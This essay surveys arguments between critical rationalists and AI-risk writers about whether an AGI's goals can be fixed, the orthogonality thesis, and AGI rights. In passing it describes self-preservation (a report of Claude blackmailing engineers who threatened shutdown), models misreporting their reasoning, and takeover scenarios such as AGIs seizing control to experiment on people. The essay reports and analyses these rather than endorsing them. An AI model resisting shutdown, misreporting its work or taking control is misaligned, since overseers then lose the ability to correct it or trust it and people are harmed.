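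AI-risk writers sometimes talk as if their case depended on AGI being a higher kind of mind. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre said that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth are so large. Deutsch would reject the comparison, since a person could understand a car company and a fern never will. Still, a person with one day to respond to nearly three years of an opponent's planning may have little more control than the fern.

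Others accept something close to Deutsch's picture and are still worried. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares general intelligence to the universality of computers, which a system either has or lacks, and is very pessimistic about how hard alignment will be.

A machine might give someone a great deal of power without being an AGI. Patel asked Deutsch about a hypothetical program that learned from financial history and made a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch thought most economic value comes from new ideas, which only people and AGIs can have. If a trading program did make a fortune, he said, the credit would belong to whoever had the idea for it. Even if that is a fair way to assign credit, the program's owner would still have the money.

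In Temple's favour, a thousand extra people are not much of a threat to a world of eight billion. If one AGI can do no more than they can, it would need something else, such as a new weapon or many copies of itself, to overpower everyone. But copies may be plentiful. In *AGI won't be a big deal*, a LessWrong discussion of the objection that the world already has six billion general intelligences, one participant suggests that 1,000 AGIs per person would be reasonable on economic grounds. If each ran on Temple's hypothetical processor, they would be equivalent to very roughly a million human thinkers per person.

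Copies of an AGI might also work together better than people do. Each copy would start with everything the original knew, while a new employee needs years of education and then has to learn what colleagues already know. Copies would share the original's mistakes, so they might be poor critics of one another. But an army or a company can be very effective without much internal criticism, at least for a while.

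Deutsch replies that people could use the same hardware. He expects better connections between humans and computers, "no doubt culminating in add-ons for the brain". Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Even if it is possible, an AGI would have fast hardware from the day someone switched it on, while people would first have to invent a way to attach it to themselves. Until then, they would depend on ordinary computers and any AGIs willing to help them.

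Temple could also say that copies of a person would soon form their own opinions and stop acting as a group. That might make a united attack less likely, but it depends on what the copies would want, and their universality doesn't determine that.

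## Whether an AGI's goals can be fixed, and whether they should be

Temple never sets out a full argument against the paperclip maximizer, but his remarks about controlling a mind suggest a dilemma.

1. An AGI either can criticise its goal of making paperclips or it can't.
2. If it can't, there is a subject on which it can't correct its own mistakes, so it isn't universal and people can outthink it.
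3. If it can, it may find fault with the goal and give it up, so the goal isn't fixed.
4. Either way, no AGI is permanently devoted to paperclips.

Only part of step 2 is in Temple's text. In the passage quoted on Häggström's blog, he calls limiting a universal system "a lost cause unless you're willing to lose virtually all functionality." The claim that people could outthink whatever remained is a reconstruction, as are steps 3 and 4, though those two steps fit his view that people can criticise any idea.

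Other followers of Popper and Deutsch make nearly the same argument. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an undated essay by a writer identified only as Eli, paraphrases it from discussions with critical rationalists on Twitter. In their view, goals are ideas like any others. Someone born with a fear of heights can learn to love skydiving, and an AGI could overcome whatever its designers built into it. They think trying to align it would either break its creativity or produce a "slave-monstrosity" with frozen values. The second outcome is a problem for step 2, because it allows that a mind might stay creative with its values frozen.

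### Blocking a thought

Temple doesn't explain in that passage why the limits would have such serious drawbacks, but one possible reason comes from computer science. Suppose designers want to stop an AGI from ever concluding that paperclips aren't worth making. It might reach that conclusion by asking what it would regret, or by writing a story about a robot that changes its mind, and it needs the same abilities for other work. The designers also couldn't rely on a program to check every line of thought in advance, because by Rice's theorem, no program can examine every other program and always tell correctly whether it will behave in a given way. A filter would either miss some routes to the conclusion or block a good deal of harmless thinking.

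This is a decent argument against controlling a mind by forbidding thoughts. But an AGI might be free to think anything about paperclips and still have no reason to stop making them.

### Questioning a goal without dropping it

Eli agrees with the critical rationalists that an AGI's goals would be ideas. He expects those goals to change, perhaps more than a human's do, because an AGI could edit its own code. He also thinks it would be abhorrent to lock his present values into an AGI. He disagrees with the critical rationalists about how anyone criticises a goal.

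His example is a student who plans to become a doctor. The student may criticize this plan by asking whether the work would make him happy, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants his parents to love him. Each criticism appeals to something else he cares about. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange because that would make more things orange, the reasoning would be valid, but he would ignore it.

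A paperclip maximizer cares about only one thing. As in the original thought experiment, it judges a proposal to pursue human happiness by its current goal, so it compares

E[paperclips | keep the present goal] with E[paperclips | switch to happiness],

where E is the number it expects. The first is larger, so it keeps its goal. A comparison in units of happiness would favour switching, but the machine would have a reason to make that comparison only after it had switched. It can understand the proposal perfectly and still reject it. Step 3 of the dilemma therefore fails, since a goal can be open to criticism and survive it indefinitely.

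Eli thinks people work this way too. He says that asexual people would refuse a pill to raise their sex drive, and people with a strong sex drive would refuse one that removed it, so both groups would stay as they are. He bases this partly on worksheets from his workshops. But on those worksheets, people answered whether they would rather make everyone in the world asexual or bisexual, not whether they would change themselves.

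People sometimes abandon their deepest aims, for instance when they lose a religious faith. Eli would presumably say they did so because of some other value, such as honesty. A Popperian could fairly object that any change of goal can be explained this way, although Eli does invite counterexamples.

Temple's supporters could also object that a mind with exactly one goal is unrealistic, because anyone who creates knowledge has to care about finding errors and about which problems are worth solving. Eli himself expects a mind with conflicting goals to drop some of them as it criticises them. But a mind can care about errors without caring about people, and a paperclip maximizer would want true beliefs anyway, because false ones would lead it to make fewer paperclips.

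Some alignment writers agree with Temple that nobody knows how to keep a reflective mind's goals from changing. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that whatever determines such a mind's goals will last only if it has some property that makes it last, and that most people working on today's systems aren't thinking about this. If so, Temple is right that the problem is unsolved, but that doesn't mean it can't be solved.

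Eli also uses universality to argue against his opponents. He asks why a universal computer couldn't run a paperclip maximizer if it can run any program. They could reply that it can, but that the program wouldn't be a person. That may be true, but it is reassuring only if such a program would also be bad at science or strategy.

### What denying orthogonality commits one to

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong avoids the question of what counts as a person by treating intelligence as efficiency, or how well something achieves its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. He argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe that, for some goal, no efficient program that pursues it could exist. They must also believe that a society with a million years and huge resources couldn't build one, even if a powerful being threatened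 to destroy everyone who failed, and that neither training nor evolution could produce one. Finally, they must believe that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal couldn't achieve it.

Temple could accept some of this, since some things, such as a perpetual-motion machine, can't be built however long anyone tries. But he would reject one of Armstrong's examples, AIXI, a theoretical agent that would pursue any reward it was given. AIXI makes its predictions by Solomonoff induction, and Armstrong says that no real computer could run it.

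The example of a society is harder for Temple to answer. Its members are universal knowledge creators who could presumably work towards a strange goal together. They might eventually criticise the goal and give it up, but that could take a very long time. The Egyptians, for example, built elaborate royal tombs for well over a thousand years.

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. He says his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines people could build, but don't prove it. He thinks it matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. To dismiss that warning, Temple would need to show that intelligence at least tends to improve an agent's goals.

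### Does better knowledge bring better values?

Temple comes close to saying so in two passages quoted on Häggström's blog. In one, he says AGI researchers who understood classical liberalism better would find it easier to recognise slavery and stop advocating it. But those researchers presumably oppose slavery already. In the other, he says societies with better moral philosophy have been more successful. He is claiming that good values help a society succeed, but a society could succeed for other reasons.

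Deutsch made the broader claim to Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge." He was talking about how to keep children away from drugs, and he meant partly that adults haven't found out how to persuade them. So the person who lacks the knowledge can be someone other than the one who acts badly. For example, a dictator may know a great deal, while everyone else doesn't know how to stop him.

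The critic in *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism* took Deutsch to believe that incorrect values weaken whoever holds them, and called this "Right Makes Might". A commenter sympathetic to Deutsch guessed that Deutsch regards morality as independent of human wishes, and that people's preferences come to fit it as they learn. The commenter did not claim to speak for Deutsch, so the comment is weak evidence of his views and does not show what Temple thinks.

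The usual objection, from David Hume, is that facts alone can't tell anyone what to want. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, an essay by a blogger influenced by Deutsch, gives Deutsch's answer. Facts don't logically imply scientific theories either, but people use facts to criticise theories, and they can criticise moral explanations in the same way. For example, a bestselling book by a slave wouldn't have disproved the claim that providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would have undermined many people's explanations of slavery and perhaps made them question other beliefs.

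Many moral arguments do succeed this way. But the book could embarrass only slaveholders who justified slavery with claims about what black people were like. A slaveholder who said only that he enjoyed the money would have had nothing to retract, and neither would a paperclip maximizer.

### A serial killer who thinks at light speed

The blogger wrote the Deep Dish essay to answer critics of an earlier post, in which he had explained why he was no longer an "AI doomer". He admitted that his case against orthogonality had been confused, and said he had meant that an AGI could always explain its goals and that reason could persuade it. A reader called Ali Afroz replied that a paperclip maximizer could also explain that it makes paperclips because its programmers made it want to. An AGI that can explain its goals may still not be persuaded by our reasons.

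Another critic, the psychology lecturer Lance Bush, questioned the blogger's account of moral progress, in which people criticise moral ideas and keep the best ones. Bush wrote that people have different conceptions of what is best, and that nothing in this process explains why their values would converge any more than their favourite colours do. The blogger declined to argue the point for now.

He also compared AGIs with people, arguing that nobody can force another person to want exactly the right things and that the world already contains serial killers and ruthless dictators. A reader called Jacob answered that serial killers think at human speed, and that other people can imprison or kill them. The blogger conceded that he had no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath. He still accepts Deutsch's theory of minds and thinks an AGI could reprogram any instincts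 that conflicted with its best moral explanations. But he now believes that an AGI's speed might make it "a categorically different kind of being", and he hopes that people will build very capable tools and, at least for now, no AGI.

The critical rationalists in Eli's essay concede that an AGI might get "hung up" on a bad idea, as people do, and that a powerful one could do a lot of damage before it got unstuck. They still don't think this makes doom likely. Slavery is a discouraging precedent, because it lasted for thousands of years even though slaveholders were universal knowledge creators by Temple's definition. Thinking faster might help an AGI notice its mistakes sooner, but it could also give the AGI less time to notice them before acting.

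A goal that sounds admirable can still leave out everything people care about. One of Eli's opponents suggested that AGIs interested only in understanding the universe would keep human civilisation going so they could learn politics from it. Eli answered that they could read the books first, then take control and experiment on whatever people they needed.

### "Friendly AI" and slavery

Temple thinks people shouldn't fix an AGI's goals even if they could. He describes friendly AI as an attempt to build an AGI that is "incapable of disagreeing with us". He argues that if an AGI is a person, this amounts to making a slave.

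The charge of slavery is hard to reconcile with his technical argument. If controlling an AGI's mind always fails, nobody will enslave an AGI that way. If it works only by destroying nearly everything the system can do, what is left isn't a person by Temple's definition. His moral objection must therefore apply to cases where the control partly works, or to the attempt itself, which may well be wrong even if it is bound to fail.

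Häggström objected that if the argument were correct, it would be wrong to bring up children to share our values, since a successful upbringing would make them slaves to those values. The anonymous commenter replied that the wrong lies in denying a child or an AGI freedom of thought and choice. Häggström said that an aligned AGI could think in any way a human can. The commenter answered that its goals wouldn't be its own, because its maker would have chosen them.

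Häggström answered that a goal you have is automatically your own. He said his own goals came from his genes, his upbringing and everything else around him, but he is happy with them and still does what he wants. He expected AGIs to be similarly content. The commenter said this sounded like determinism, and quoted Temple's view that anyone who rejects free will has to explain what remains of moral philosophy. Häggström replied that people do make choices and that moral philosophy matters, but that neither depends on free will. He said adding randomness wouldn't help, because he wouldn't feel any freer if a roulette wheel determined his choices.

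He is right that the origin of a goal can't be the whole problem. Nobody chooses the values they start with, and an AGI's designers would have to start it with something. But Temple's complaint is about a mind that can't disagree, and well-raised children often reject what their parents taught them. An AGI that could do the same wouldn't be a slave by Temple's description, though its makers would have no guarantee of what it would do. Some people who fear AGI don't want such a guarantee. Eli hopes AGIs will help people work out what is good, and says alignment was never about locking in anyone's current values.

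### Raising an AGI

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* answers Temple's question about how to parent an AGI by recommending Taking Children Seriously. On this view, nobody can upload knowledge into a mind. People can only present an idea and persuade the AGI to recreate it for itself, by guessing and criticising. The essay says pressure would damage an AGI's ability to reason, as it damages children's. It also says people and AGIs should respect each other's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, or risk war.

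Deutsch told Naval that an AGI must own the computer it runs on, because the computer is its body and it would otherwise be a slave. If it wants to copy itself without sharing that computer, someone has to buy another one. Societies would also have to decide whether a billion copies should get a billion votes or share one. This doesn't worry Deutsch much, because children and recent immigrants already have human rights without a vote. His position is more cautious than Temple's demand for full rights and citizenship, which, without new voting rules, would let a rich AGI gain a majority by buying computers for enough copies of itself.

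Naval asked about mistakes that can't be undone, such as a child taking fentanyl. Deutsch answered that society already uses force to keep children from drugs, and many of them take drugs anyway. He said that anyone raising this as an objection to Taking Children Seriously would need to explain why treating children as people would make the problem worse. That is a reasonable reply about drugs, but with a powerful AGI, an irreversible mistake might harm other people, and there might not be a second chance to raise it better.

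Parents also get a lot of help from evolution. Eli lists empathy, loneliness, a sense of fairness and the desire to be liked among the dispositions most people are born with. He thinks these don't determine anyone's values, but that arguments about values depend on them. A parent who tells a child that hitting hurts is relying on the child to care about hurting others. An AGI might not care unless its designers had made it capable of caring, and it isn't clear whether Temple would call designing it that way good parenting or mind control.

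### Training and the treatment of today's models

Developers don't raise today's models this way. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to do whatever earns a high score. One of the Deep Dish blogger's readers argued that reinforcing behaviour instils motivation, and that instrumental convergence would then give a smart AI a reason to protect itself. The blogger accepted this reasoning about agents but doubted that language models would become agents. He said he wasn't worried by reports that Claude had blackmailed engineers who threatened to shut it down, because researchers had prompted it to play a part. Ali Afroz thought it didn't matter whether a system has goals of its own if it behaves as though it does.

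More training can change a model's behaviour, so whatever training instils isn't fixed the way a paperclip maximizer's goal is. But training doesn't work by giving the model a good argument. Persuasion would also be difficult, because a model may not report its reasoning accurately. Jacob gave the example of Claude doing a long division by an unfamiliar method and then describing the conventional one. The blogger replied that these problems matter but concern language models, and that an AGI will be a completely different type of thing. Temple could give the same reply, but people would still have to deal with what language models do.

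A related dispute is about what people owe AI systems. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, have focused too much on AI welfare, perhaps because of their history with animal welfare, and that AI rights deserve support too. Rights would give an AI control over its own life and resources. Campaigners have sought similar rights for minorities, such as the right to own property, choose their work and go to court.

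Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. He warns that many people will come to believe they are conscious anyway, and will argue for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship.

Temple wants AGIs to have the rights and citizenship that Suleyman warns about. If AGIs are persons, protecting only their welfare would be like banning the beating of slaves without freeing them. The difficulty of controlling AGIs wouldn't justify denying them rights, just as it wouldn't for humans.

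Temple thinks the ability to create knowledge makes something a person, while Suleyman's argument is about consciousness and suffering. On Temple's view, treating a machine correctly therefore depends on recognising whether it has that ability. Someone who failed to recognise it would keep a person as property, while wrongly attributing it to a dangerous tool might lead people to give that tool legal independence.
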